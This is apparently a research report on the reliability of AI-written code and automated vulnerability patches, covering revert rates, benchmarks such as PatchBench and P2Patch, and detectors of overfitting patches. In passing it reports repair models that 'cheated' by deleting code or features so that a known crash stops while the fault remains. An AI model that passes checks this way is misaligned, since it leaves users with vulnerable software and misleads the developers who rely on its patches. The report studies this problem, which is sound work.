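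After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests were about as likely to receive a human review as other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments. Human review became rarer because there were too many pull requests of every kind. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests were AI-written.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix their own AI-written code more often. In the week after merging an AI-written pull request, a developer was 5.3 points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging another pull request, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. This suggests that the developers were busier in general, not mainly cleaning up mistakes.

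The researchers treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is reasonable because a large increase in obvious failures would probably have led to more reverts. They also say the measures miss both defects and harm to maintainability.

### Why a flat revert rate can hide defects

A defect leads to a revert only if someone notices the wrong behaviour, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of correcting it. An overfitting patch is hard to notice because it passes the tests. If it is wrong only for rare inputs, users may not encounter the problem for months.

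The revert rate can therefore stay the same while the number of hidden defects grows. In this invented example, developers revert half of the defective changes they notice and fix the other half.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Defective changes | 50 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Chance that someone notices a defect | 40% | 20% |
| Defects noticed | 20 | 40 |
| Changes reverted | 10 (1%) | 20 (1%) |
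| Defects still hidden | 30 | 160 |

The revert rate is 1% in both periods, but the later period has more than five times as many hidden defects. The chance of noticing a defect could fall this much if fewer people read the code and know how it should behave. We can't tell from the data collected by He and colleagues whether this happened at the company.

Rapid growth in the number of changes is also enough to lower the revert rate. The rate is this month's reverts divided by this month's changes, but most of those reverts undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer changes. If volume grows by 10% a month and reverts come two months after the change, the rate is about a sixth too low.

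Developers may also have become less inclined to revert, because fixing a faulty change may be easier than undoing it when an AI tool can write the fix in minutes. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes could be for old bugs that developers now had time for, or for new bugs in AI-written code. The researchers couldn't tell which because they didn't have the company's issue tracker.

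Counting reverts and follow-up fixes captures only the defects people have found. To estimate how many remain, researchers would have to test a random sample of merged changes, including ones nobody has complained about, against the intended behaviour.

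## How often do security patches that pass leave the vulnerability open?

In a 2026 benchmark of 11 repair agents, 14% to 27% of the patches that stopped a known crash still let the program crash on related inputs, depending on the agent. Other patches closed the vulnerability but broke valid behaviour, bringing the total share of wrong patches to 36% to 56%. The tasks were deliberately difficult, and human developers' official fixes are sometimes incomplete too.

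### The crash check

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use, for example to read private data or take control of a program. Vulnerability reports often include an input that triggers the bug, called a proof of concept, which repair tools use as their failing test. *PatchIsland* (2026), which presents a system of cooperating repair agents, lists the usual checks: compile the patched program, try to reproduce the vulnerability, and run the project's existing tests.

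A security patch, like any other patch, can pass its tests and still be wrong, but the consequences can be worse because an attacker can search for the rare input that still triggers the vulnerability.

A program can also go wrong in one place and crash much later in another, so a patch can stop the crash without correcting the fault. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns that a patch can pass the known input, the project's tests and even fuzzing, which runs the program on many generated inputs, while the fault remains reachable by another path. A tool can also stop the crash by deleting the feature, as GenProg did when it brought back an old security hole in libtiff.

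### A length check at one of two callers

This C program stores names in a field with room for 15 characters.

```c
void set_name(char *field, const char *name) {
    strcpy(field, name);    /* copies without checking the length */
}

void add_user(struct user *u, const char *name) {
    set_name(u->name, name);
}

void rename_user(struct user *u, const char *name) {
    set_name(u->name, name);
}
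```

A longer name overwrites whatever the program stores next to the field. Suppose someone reports that `add_user` crashes on a 40-character name, and the project's tests only use names of up to 8 characters. A repair tool adds this line at the start of `add_user`:

```c
if (strlen(name) > 15) return;
```

The reported crash stops and the tests pass, but `rename_user` still calls `set_name` without a check. The line belongs in `set_name`, which both callers use. Even there, a tool could choose the wrong limit:

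| Patch | Reported crash | Existing tests | Long name in `rename_user` | Valid 12-character name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 15 in `add_user` | Stops | Pass | **Overflows** | Works |
| Limit of 8 in `set_name` | Stops | Pass | Rejected | **Rejected** |
| Limit of 15 in `set_name` | Stops | Pass | Rejected | Works |

The first patch is an incomplete fix, and the second is a regression. Many of the stricter checks below reject both, but only the first leaves the vulnerability open.

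### Flaws that agents left in place

In *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied silent failures, their term for patches that pass basic checks but still contain a vulnerability. They tested six agent frameworks on 150 Python tasks, running each framework with six language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Of the 5,400 runs, 3,684 produced a valid change.

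The basic check here required the patched code to parse, load its imports, keep the original functions and classes, and pass any tests the task had. Half of the tasks had none, and the check did not involve a crash. It accepted 3,175 patches, or 86% of the valid changes.

A static analyser and a score for risky code patterns then flagged 331 of the accepted patches. A researcher read all 331 and confirmed 95 silent failures, which is 3.0% of the patches that had passed. In 73 of the 95, the agent failed to remove vulnerable code that was already in the file it received. In 19 others, the agent introduced the vulnerable code. In one case, an agent completed the requested repair to a sorting feature but left an unsafe setting in place, and a reviewing agent approved the patch.

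The 3.0% is a minimum, because the researchers read only the patches that the automatic screens flagged, and the screens may have missed many vulnerable ones. The screens were wrong about 236 of the 331 patches they flagged. The rate also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. All 95 failures came from 19 of the 150 tasks, and one task accounted for 16 of them.

### Attacking the patched program

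In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) tested patches for 101 known vulnerabilities in Java and C/C++ projects by having a second agent attack them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, powered both the agent that wrote the patches and the one that attacked them. Once a patch blocked the first attack, the attacking agent looked for another way to reach the same weakness.

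The attacking agent got past the patch in 41 of the 101 runs, with rates from 31% to 47% across four models. The researchers confirmed every attack by running it, but they did not automatically check how much it differed from earlier ones. Some attacks may have been minor variations, though the patch still failed to stop them. The other patches may also be insecure, because the agent had a limited number of attempts.

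The researchers also wrote 324 attack inputs that the official fixes block and that no agent saw. They used these to check LoopRepair, an earlier tool that accepts a patch once a single crashing input no longer crashes the program. LoopRepair had accepted patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities, but its patches blocked all the new attacks for only 10 of the 39 vulnerabilities the researchers could measure.

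*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks separately whether a patch leaves the vulnerability open and whether it breaks the program's behaviour. It has 213 tasks from C and C++ projects. For each task, the researchers used fuzzing to find more inputs that trigger the original crash, and the patch had to prevent the crash on all of them. They then ran harmless inputs and compared the patched program's output with that of a version they had fixed themselves. The patch also had to pass the project's unit tests.

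The table shows the share of tasks that passed at each stage for seven of the 11 agents. The last three are systems from a competition described below. The researchers ran these systems with newer models.

| Agent | Known crash stops | Related crashes also stop | Valid behaviour also preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
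| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

Of the Codex patches that stopped the known crash, 16% left related crashes unfixed. Another 23% stopped all the crashes tested but failed the behaviour checks. This second group accounts for more than half of the gap between the first and last columns.

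Checking only whether a patch stops the known crash also understates progress. With OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, GPT-5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol are two points apart on that check, but GPT-5.6 Sol is 16 points ahead on the full set of checks.

Some fixes are incomplete because agents tend to edit the code where the crash appears. Shen and colleagues looked at 92 tasks from an earlier benchmark. In all of them, the developers had fixed the fault outside the functions listed in the crash report, but Codex still changed one of the listed functions in 64% of its patches.

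One of these tasks concerned mruby, an implementation of the Ruby language. Its compiler sometimes passed arguments in the wrong form, which made the interpreter read memory it should not have. The developers corrected the compiler. The agent instead added a check to one of the several routines that read arguments, which left the others unprotected, as in the two-caller problem. Even the protected routine could still silently use the wrong arguments.

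### Testing what the developers intended

Attack inputs can show that a vulnerability remains, but they can't show that a patch preserves what the program is supposed to do. The survey *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) says that checking that a patch does so requires comprehensive testing of the program's behaviour.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, used the tests that developers added with their own fixes. The 112 bugs come from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust. The models received a written report and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the crashing input.

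| Model | Crash stops | Developers' new tests pass | Share of crash-stopping patches that fail those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The projects' older tests detected few of these failures. Opus 4.7's patches passed them for 94.6% of the bugs.

A bug in PHP's `range` function shows why a patch can fail the new tests without leaving the vulnerability open. The function makes a list of values between two endpoints, and it crashed when one endpoint had the wrong type. A patch could stop the crash by raising an error whenever either endpoint was not text, but it would also reject valid calls such as `range(9.9, '0')`, where only one endpoint is text. The 32.7% is therefore the share of patches that failed the new tests, and only some of those patches may have left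 the program open to attack.

In another experiment, Le, Shi and Xing showed Claude Sonnet 4 the crash-triggering code that would be used to check its patches for the 62 Go bugs. The number of patches that stopped the crash rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30.

Meta (2025) found a larger gap with older models and a much simpler repair tool. Its benchmark, AutoPatchBench, contains C and C++ vulnerabilities discovered by fuzzing. The tool gave a model the functions named in the crash report, had it rewrite one of them, and let it try again if the program failed to build or still crashed. The 113 tasks were relatively simple, with each fault confined to a single function.

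Each model's patches passed this basic check on about 60% of the tasks. Meta then fuzzed the patched programs for ten minutes and compared their internal state with that of the officially fixed versions. The patches passed both checks on only 5% to 11% of the tasks. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate fell from 61.1% to 5.3%, so about 91% of the patches that passed the basic check failed the stricter one.

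Security experts reviewed 44 of Llama 4 Maverick's patches that had passed the fuzzing, and accepted only 5. Meta says models "cheated" more often, for example by removing code to prevent the crash, when they had to retry within the same conversation.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a competition for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. According to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), seven of 42 teams reached the final, held at the DEF CON security conference in 2025.

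DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems found 54 of the 70 known vulnerabilities in the final and patched 43, or 61% of the 70. The organisers tested each patch against attack inputs from all the teams, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail. This check is stricter than testing against a single crashing input, but DARPA's totals do not include a success rate under the weaker check.

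The teams also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and DARPA counts 11 patches for such flaws, all for Java programs. These totals do not show whether the patches were complete.

Shen and colleagues cite a later study of patches from Claude Code and from Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis. In that study, 16% to 38% of the patches that had passed every automatic check were semantically incorrect. The gap was larger when Shen and colleagues reran Atlantis, whose success rate fell from 92.0% under the crash check to 48.4% under all the checks. However, the two studies used different tasks, and PatchBench selects for faults that are hard to locate.

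### What counts as a failure

The studies use different tasks and different definitions of failure, so their rates do not form a trend.

| Study | Patches that passed the basic check | Share that failed the stricter check | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 3,175, from 36 combinations of framework and model | At least 3.0% | Vulnerable code remains or is new |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | LoopRepair's, for 30 vulnerabilities | About two thirds | An attack still works |
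| Shen and colleagues | Codex's, for 97.2% of 213 tasks | 16% | A related crash remains |
| Shen and colleagues | The same patches | 39% | A related crash remains, or behaviour is wrong |
| Le, Shi and Xing | Claude Opus 4.7's, for 90.2% of 112 bugs | 32.7% | Behaviour differs from what the developers' tests require |
| Meta | Gemini 1.5 Pro's, for 61.1% of 113 tasks | About 91% | A crash remains, or internal state differs |

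The term "overfitting rate" can mean different things. *ExploreRepair* (2026) uses it for the share of all vulnerabilities tested, including those for which the tool found no patch that blocked the attack. In that study, an overfitting patch blocks the known attack but fails the project's unit tests. This report would not call such a patch plausible.

Stricter checks can also reject valid fixes. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) reports that five of its security tests did this, and that correcting them raised each model's success rate by 3 to 7 points. Le, Shi and Xing describe a benchmark that failed a correct fix for a web framework because the agent had edited the same test file as the developers. The benchmark software could not add the developers' test to the changed file. The researchers now restore such files before testing.

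Meta's comparison of internal state could also reject correct patches, because two programs can reach the same result in different ways. In the sample of 44 patches, it accepted all 5 that the experts had approved and 7 that they had rejected. Its only errors in this sample were therefore accepting bad patches, but 5 good patches are too few to establish how often it rejects valid ones.

The choice of tasks also affects the rates. Shen and colleagues kept only vulnerabilities that developers had fixed outside the functions in the crash report, so agents could not find the right place by following the report alone. A typical set of crashes would probably be easier. In the Google study, Passerine's plausible patches were more reliable for bugs found by sanitizers than for bugs reported by people.

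Public benchmarks can make agents look better than they are. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the agents' patches on an earlier benchmark closely resembled the developers' own, which suggests that the models had memorised some of the fixes. To reduce this problem in PatchBench, they moved the vulnerabilities into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code.

### Gaps in human fixes

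Human developers make incomplete security fixes too. The survey *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites a study in which about 7% of security patches did not fully fix the vulnerability and another 5% introduced a new one.

Iranmanesh and colleagues searched for gaps in the official fixes for 101 vulnerabilities. For 40 of the vulnerabilities, they wrote at least one attack input that still worked after the fix. They treat these as candidate gaps, and the projects' developers later closed 14 of them.

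One incomplete fix was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. The 2016 fix was meant to keep extracted files inside the chosen directory, but it compared file paths as plain text and did not fully enforce the boundary. The developers corrected the comparison in 2025. A benchmark that used the 2016 fix as its reference patch would have accepted an agent's patch with the same gap.

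## Can wrong patches be detected without a person?

Wrong patches can't be detected reliably without a person. An overfitting detector is a program that predicts whether a patch that passes the tests is wrong. In a 2026 comparison on realistic sets of patches, the most accurate detector was wrong about 60% of the patches it accepted from older repair tools. Some checks are more trustworthy, but they require information such as the developers' own fix or a complete specification, which a repair tool in live use usually lacks.

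### Generating more tests

A program can easily generate new test inputs, but it also needs the right output for each one. Ye and colleagues took the right outputs from the reference patch. They used two test generators, EvoSuite and Randoop, to record what the human-fixed program did on each input. Tests made this way for 1900 and 2400 would catch both wrong leap-year patches, the deleted check and the special case.

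This method suits research, where the reference patch already exists and later studies can reuse the tests. Tests that other researchers generated years earlier for the same bugs caught 219 of the 381 patches labelled overfitting. Generating tests took over 87% of the total time, so reusing existing ones saved a lot of it.

In live use there is no reference patch, because the repair tool is being run to produce the fix. If test generators take their expected results from the faulty program instead, those results include the bug. A generated test would then expect 2400 not to be a leap year, so the correct patch would fail it and the special-case patch would pass.

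A detector called Opad avoids this problem by looking only for new crashes. In *Attention*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested a Java version of it on 1,988 plausible patches, of which 83 were correct. With EvoSuite's tests, Opad rejected 267 of the 1,905 wrong patches (14%) and 2 of the correct ones. Most wrong patches got through because, like the two leap-year patches, they gave wrong answers without crashing. Opad also rejected 14% of the developers' own fixes, partly because some of the generated tests relied on the faulty program's behaviour.

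### Comparing runs before and after a patch

A correct patch should greatly change what the program does on a failing test and hardly change what it does on a passing one. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, built a detector on this idea, known as PATCH-SIM. It works as follows:

1. Randoop generates new inputs that run the code the patch changes. The detector keeps up to 20 of them.
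2. Nobody has said what the right outputs are, so the detector guesses which inputs the faulty program handles correctly. It lists the statements that the program executes on each input and finds the original test with the most similar list. If that test passes, the new input counts as passing, and if it fails, the new input counts as failing.
3. The detector runs every test before and after the patch and measures how far the list of executed statements has changed.
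4. It rejects the patch if any passing test changes by 0.25 or more, or by at least as much as the failing tests change on average.

The measure of change is

```text
distance = 1 - (length of the longest common subsequence) / (length of the longer list)
```

where the longest common subsequence is the longest list that you can get from both lists by only deleting entries. The distance is 0 for identical runs and 1 for runs with nothing in common.

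In the faulty leap-year function, A is the century check, B is the line `return False` and C is the last line. The function runs A and C for 2024, and A and B for 2000. The table shows the results of applying the rule to four patches. An edited statement counts as a new one. The fourth patch is also correct, but it adds the check `if year % 400 == 0: return True` at the top.

| Patch | Change for 2024 (passing) | Change for 2000 (failing) | Verdict |
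|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, edits B | 0 | 0.5 | Accept |
| Deleted check | 0.5 | 1 | Reject |
| Special case for 2000 | 0.33 | 1 | Reject |
| Correct, new check at the top | 0.33 | 1 | **Reject** |

The last two patches change the runs by the same amounts, so the detector can't use these tests to distinguish them, although one is wrong and the other is right. The effect of an extra line is exaggerated here because the function is so short. In a run of thousands of statements, one extra check would barely change the run, and the detector would probably accept both patches.

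The guess in step 2 can also be wrong. The faulty function runs A and B for 1900, just as it does for 2000, so the detector would count 1900 as a failing input even though the function handles it correctly.

In the original experiment, PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches from older Java tools and none of the 29 correct ones. Of the 77 patches it accepted, 48 (62%) were wrong. It also rejected 16 of 194 developers' fixes, which tend to change more code than the tools' patches.

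It did worse in later evaluations. Yang and colleagues found that it rejected 65 of 175 fixes written by developers. They also cite an experiment with patches from 21 repair tools, in which it caught 39% of the wrong patches and rejected 22% of the correct ones.

### Learning what wrong patches look like

Other detectors learn from patches that people have labelled. ODS, which never runs the program, describes each patch by 202 features of its code, such as whether it changes a local variable or moves a line. It trains a set of decision trees on the labelled patches and uses the trees to classify new patches.

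Similar-looking patches can have very different effects. Song and Oh (2025), in *Enhancing APR with PRISM*, give an example from two bugs in a Java charting library. Both patches change `!=` to `==` in a check for missing data:

```java
if (dataset == null) { return result; }         // correct
if (masd == null) { result = masd.getMean(); }  // wrong
```

ODS rejects both patches. The first makes the method return early when there is no data, which prevents a crash further down. The second crashes because it calls a method on an object that does not exist.

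Song and Oh's own detector, PRISM, looks for changes in behaviour instead. It analyses the old and new code without running either and compares the results. It finds that the first patch removes a possible crash, while the second introduces a new crash and makes the method return the same value whenever it doesn't crash.

PRISM uses 66 features of this kind. It uses labelled patches to learn a logical formula that describes correct ones, such as "removes a crash and does not make a method constant". It looks for the formula that rejects the most wrong patches while accepting at least 90% of the correct ones in the training data. A person can read the formula and see why PRISM rejected a patch.

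Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *ComPass*, let a model find its own features. They started with BERT, a small language model that had not been trained on code, and proceeded in three stages:

1. They rewrote about 485,000 pieces of code with 18 rules that preserve behaviour, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop.
2. They trained BERT to represent each piece of code as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for two versions of the same code and different numbers for unrelated code.
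3. They gave it the faulty and patched code from labelled patches, and trained a classifier to predict from the two lists whether the patch was correct.

ComPass classified 88% of 2,274 patches correctly. However, developers wrote 965 of the 1,169 correct patches and none of the wrong ones. A classifier that accepted every patch by a developer and rejected every patch by a repair tool would classify 91% correctly. ComPass may not work this way, but we can't rule that out from its overall score.

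### Language models as judges

A simpler approach is to show a language model the patch and ask whether it is correct. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, which judged 62% of the same patches correctly. Calling every patch correct would have been right 51% of the time.

The prompt may have caused some of the errors. It required the model to fill in a field called `is_overfitting` with 0 for an overfitting patch and 1 for a correct one, the opposite of what the name suggests. The model's input also contained only the code before and after the patch, without a bug report or tests, so it had to infer the intended behaviour from the code alone. The result is weak evidence about current models.

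Any model used as a judge needs information about what the program should do. Its training data may include the leap-year rule, but not how one company calculates its discounts. Its mistakes also need to differ from those of the model that wrote the patch. If both misinterpret the issue in the same way, the judge will approve the wrong patch, just as a generated test can contain the same mistake as the patch.

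A rejection is easier to trust if the judge has to supply an input on which the patch fails. The attacking agent in P2Patch did this, and anyone could rerun its attacks. A judge can't support an approval this way, because one input can't show that a patch is correct.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can support approving a patch because it covers every input. It requires a precise statement of the intended behaviour, called a formal specification, and a proof tool that can handle the program.

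The specification for the leap-year function is the full calendar rule. The proof tool searches for a year on which the patch and the specification disagree. It could find 1900 for the patch that deletes the century check and 2400 for the patch that adds a special case. For the correct patch, it would prove that no such year exists.

A proof shows only that the patch meets the specification, which may itself be wrong. If someone specifies that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, the tool will prove that the patch with the deleted check is correct.

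A partial specification can still help. Suppose the developers say only that the patch should not change the answer for any year that isn't divisible by 400. The proof tool can then compare the old and new functions on all those years without knowing the right answers. It would reject the deletion, which changes the answer for 1900, but accept the special case. This check can rule out regressions outside the part of the program the patch is supposed to change, but not an incomplete fix.

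Yang and colleagues note that some repair tools use formal verification. But correctness is undecidable in general, so a proof tool may fail to verify a correct patch even with a complete specification.

### Detectors against random selection

Most studies of detectors use patches collected from many separate experiments. Williams and colleagues instead used patches from repair tools that had all run on the same bugs with the same time limit. One set contains 819 patches that ten older tools produced for 92 Java bugs. The other contains 170 patches that RepairLLaMA, a tool based on a language model, produced for 50 bugs.

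They tested six detectors but left MIPI out of the comparison because it crashed on about half the patches in the first set. The table covers four of the remaining five, on the 798 patches from the first set that all five could process. The naturalness detector measures how predictable the code is to a language model. Invalidator runs the program and checks its behaviour. The other two learn from data, and one of them, LLM4PatchCorrect, uses StarCoder-7B, a small language model for code.

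| Detector | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Wrong share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| Naturalness | 54% | 49% | 83% |
| Invalidator | 92% | 35% | 79% |
| Tian and colleagues' classifier | 27% | 71% | 85% |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | 45% | 87% | 60% |

To find out whether a detector saves a developer any work, Williams and colleagues compared it with choosing patches at random. Petke and colleagues had proposed this comparison in 2024. If a bug has *N* plausible patches, of which *K* are correct, and a developer reads *n* of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one correct patch is

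```text
1 - C(N - K, n) / C(N, n)
```

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that all *n* patches are wrong. With six patches, two of them correct, there are 15 ways to choose two patches, and 6 of those contain only wrong ones. The chance of seeing a correct patch is 1 − 6/15 = 0.6. It rises to 0.8 for three patches and 0.93 for four, so the developer has to read five to be at least 95% sure of seeing a correct one.

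With a detector, the developer reads only the patches it accepts. In the worst case, all the wrong ones come first. If the detector accepts one correct patch and two wrong ones, the developer reads at most three patches instead of five. If it rejects both correct patches, it has failed for that bug.

In the first set, 45 bugs had at least one correct patch. Random selection with 95% confidence did at least as well as each of the five detectors for most of these bugs: 71% for the naturalness detector, 76% for LLM4PatchCorrect, 82% for Invalidator, 84% for Tian and colleagues' classifier and 96% for FIXCHECK.

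The paper's abstract says that random selection "outperforms" the detectors in 71% to 96% of cases, but those figures include ties. For 16 of the 45 bugs, every patch was correct, so no detector could have done better than a random choice. Random selection still did at least as well as the detectors for 55% to 93% of the remaining 29 bugs.

Detectors can save a lot of work when a bug has many patches. For one bug with 48 patches, Invalidator accepted the only correct one and rejected the rest, while a developer choosing at random would have needed to read 46 to be 95% sure of finding it. But for more than half of the bugs, reading three patches at random was enough to be 85% sure of finding a correct one. Among the learning-based detectors, LLM4PatchCorrect rejected every correct patch for 21 of the 45 bugs, and Tian and colleagues' classifier did so for 29.

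The detectors did worse on RepairLLaMA's patches. None of the five was significantly better than chance on a measure that accounts for both kinds of error. The naturalness detector accepted 77% of the wrong patches, possibly because a language model's code looks natural even when it is wrong.

### Why earlier results looked better

Many earlier studies used balanced data, with about as many correct patches as wrong ones. When correct patches are rare, a larger share of accepted patches are wrong, as also happens when a test suite is used to accept patches.

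ComPass shows how much the mix of correct and wrong patches can affect a detector's results. Its reported scores imply that it accepted about 1,029 correct patches and 125 wrong ones, so 11% of the accepted patches were wrong. If it accepted the same shares of correct and wrong patches in the first set used by Williams and colleagues, it would accept about 112 correct patches and 76 wrong ones, making 40% of the accepted patches wrong. Even 40% is probably too low, because that set contains no patches written by developers.

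Many data sets also include only the first plausible patch a repair tool found for each bug. Yang and colleagues used PraPR, which can try every edit in its search space and keep every patch that passes the tests. For one bug, it produced 39 different plausible patches, while 21 other tools together had produced 7.

ODS did much worse on PraPR's patches. The share of accepted patches that were wrong was 16% on the earlier collection from 21 tools and 94% on PraPR's patches for the same version of Defects4J. PraPR usually swaps one variable, constant or method for another of the same type, which leaves most of ODS's 202 features unchanged.

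Other detectors assume that correct patches stay closer to the original code than wrong ones. This was true of the earlier collection but not of PraPR's patches. These detectors can also give different scores to patches that do the same thing. For example, changing a condition to `false` has the same effect as deleting the block it controls, but it leaves the code looking much more like the original.

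PraPR's patches are an unusually hard test, because 96% of them were wrong and few developers would collect every patch that passes. The sets Williams and colleagues used are closer to normal use, but they also contain only Java bugs, and none of the patches came from a current agent.

### What gets through without a reviewer

Random selection works only if someone recognises the correct patch, and people sometimes approve wrong ones. If nobody reads the patches, the repair tool applies whatever the detector accepts, so the important measure is the share of accepted patches that are wrong.

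This table gives approximate counts for LLM4PatchCorrect on the 798 patches, calculated from its reported rates:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 57 | 70 | 127 |
| Wrong patches | 87 | 584 | 671 |
| Total | 144 | 654 | 798 |

LLM4PatchCorrect classifies 641 of the 798 patches correctly, an accuracy of 80%. But 87 of the 144 patches it accepts (60%) are wrong. A detector that rejected every patch would have a higher accuracy, 84%, but would be useless because it would accept no correct patches. To reduce the share of wrong patches among those it accepts to 10%, while still accepting the same 57 correct ones, LLM4PatchCorrect could accept only 6 wrong patches, which means rejecting 99% of the wrong patches instead of 87%.

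Current agents produce a much smaller share of wrong patches, which makes a detector's task easier. Suppose that 150 of an agent's 1,000 plausible patches are wrong, and that LLM4PatchCorrect is as accurate on this set as it was on RepairLLaMA's patches, accepting 37% of the correct ones and rejecting 77% of the wrong ones. It would accept about 315 correct patches and 35 wrong ones. The share of wrong patches would fall from 15% to 10%, but the detector would also reject 535 of the 850 correct patches.

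Researchers disagree about how much it matters if a detector rejects correct patches. Xiong and colleagues thought it critical to accept fewer wrong patches, even at the risk of losing some correct ones. Song and Oh argue that a detector must keep almost all correct patches, because they are scarce and rejecting one can leave a bug unfixed. They ran several detectors on 1,937 patches from ten repair tools. They wrote the simple rule-based detector in the table by hand, using patterns from PRISM's formula.

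| Detector | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Wrong share of accepted patches | Bugs whose first accepted patch was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 589 | 1,348 | 70% | 176 |
| PATCH-SIM | 392 | 1,125 | 74% | 127 |
| ODS | 160 | 277 | 63% | 58 |
| Rule-based | 555 | 707 | 56% | 174 |
| PRISM | 582 | 1,019 | 64% | 185 |

The last column adds up the results for the ten tools, so the same bug can count more than once. PRISM did best on this measure. It rejected only 7 correct patches, and by removing wrong patches that came earlier in the list, it moved a correct one to the front for 9 more bugs. A similar share of the patches ODS kept were wrong, but it rejected 429 correct ones. PATCH-SIM slightly increased the share of wrong patches, because it rejected a larger share of the correct patches than of the wrong ones.

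If the repair tool applied accepted patches without review, 56% of them would be wrong with the hand-written rules and 64% with PRISM. The rules would be the better choice by this measure, but most of the patches they accepted would still be wrong.

### When to apply no patch

A repair tool can also abstain, applying no patch and leaving the bug for a person. This matters because some bugs have no correct patch among the candidates. In the first set used by Williams and colleagues, all the patches were wrong for 47 of the 92 bugs, so a tool that always applied one would be wrong for at least 51% of the bugs, however well it ranked the patches. For RepairLLaMA, the minimum is 8 of 50 bugs, or 16%.

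The comparison with random selection leaves these bugs out because they have no correct patch for a developer to find. It therefore doesn't measure whether a detector rejects every patch for such a bug, which a repair tool without a reviewer needs the detector to do.

Some detectors accept a patch when they have too little information to judge it. PATCH-SIM does this when it has no passing test to compare. Song and Oh likewise counted a patch as accepted whenever a detector crashed. Accepting by default makes sense if a person will read the patch afterwards. If nobody will, rejecting the patch would be safer, because a wrong patch may go unnoticed while an unfixed bug stays on the list of open problems.

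Rejecting more patches helps only if the additional ones rejected are mostly wrong. Xiong and colleagues tried stricter limits on how much a patch may change the execution of a passing test. Lowering the limit from 0.25 to 0.05 led PATCH-SIM to reject 9 more wrong patches and 4 more correct ones. The share of accepted patches that were wrong fell only from 62% to 61%.

A tool could also withhold a patch unless two different detectors accept it. Williams and colleagues suggest combining detectors that run the program, which reject few correct patches, with learning-based ones, which reject more of the wrong patches. However, they found that the learning-based detectors also rejected most of the wrong patches that the others caught, so requiring both to accept a patch may remove few more wrong patches than using a learning-based detector alone.

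## How would hidden defects accumulate if nobody reviewed the patches?

If a repair tool's patches went into a program without review, hidden defects would probably build up until they surfaced as fast as new patches added them. In a simple model with ten new patches per round of maintenance, the number of hidden defects levels off at about 56 if they rarely surface, and at about 6 if they surface ten times as often. The model uses invented values, not measurements, and leaves out effects that could keep the number rising, such as tests that treat a defect as correct behaviour.

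### The chance that every patch is right

Even if few patches are wrong, a long series will probably include at least one wrong patch. In the study by Wang, Pradel and Liu, 7.8% of passing patches failed the developers' full test suite. At that rate, if errors are independent, the chance that *n* patches are all correct is 0.922^*n*, which is 48% for 9 patches, 20% for 20 and under 2% for 50.

The table compares this rate with the other estimates for SWE-bench Verified. The lowest, 4%, counts only clearly wrong patches that would also pass the full suite.

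| Share of patches that are wrong | Average number wrong in 20 | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8 | 44% |
| 7.8% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 11% | 2.2 | 10% |
| 19.8% | 4.0 | 1% |

Errors may not be independent. An agent that misunderstands one part of a program may get every patch there wrong and the rest right. Such clusters raise the chance that a given batch has no wrong patches, but they don't change the average number of wrong patches, which determines how defects build up.

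### A model of the stock of hidden defects

The model tracks the number of hidden defects, *H*, from one maintenance cycle to the next. In each cycle, the repair tool applies *m* new patches, and each hidden defect has a chance *s* of surfacing, for example because a user reports a failure. The tool then patches the defects that surfaced. Each patch, of either kind, leaves an average of *r* hidden defects. If each wrong patch leaves one defect, *r* is the share of accepted patches that are wrong.

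```text
H(next) = H - sH + r(m + sH)
```

With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.1, the first cycle leaves one hidden defect in a program that had none. The table shows later cycles for different values of *s*.

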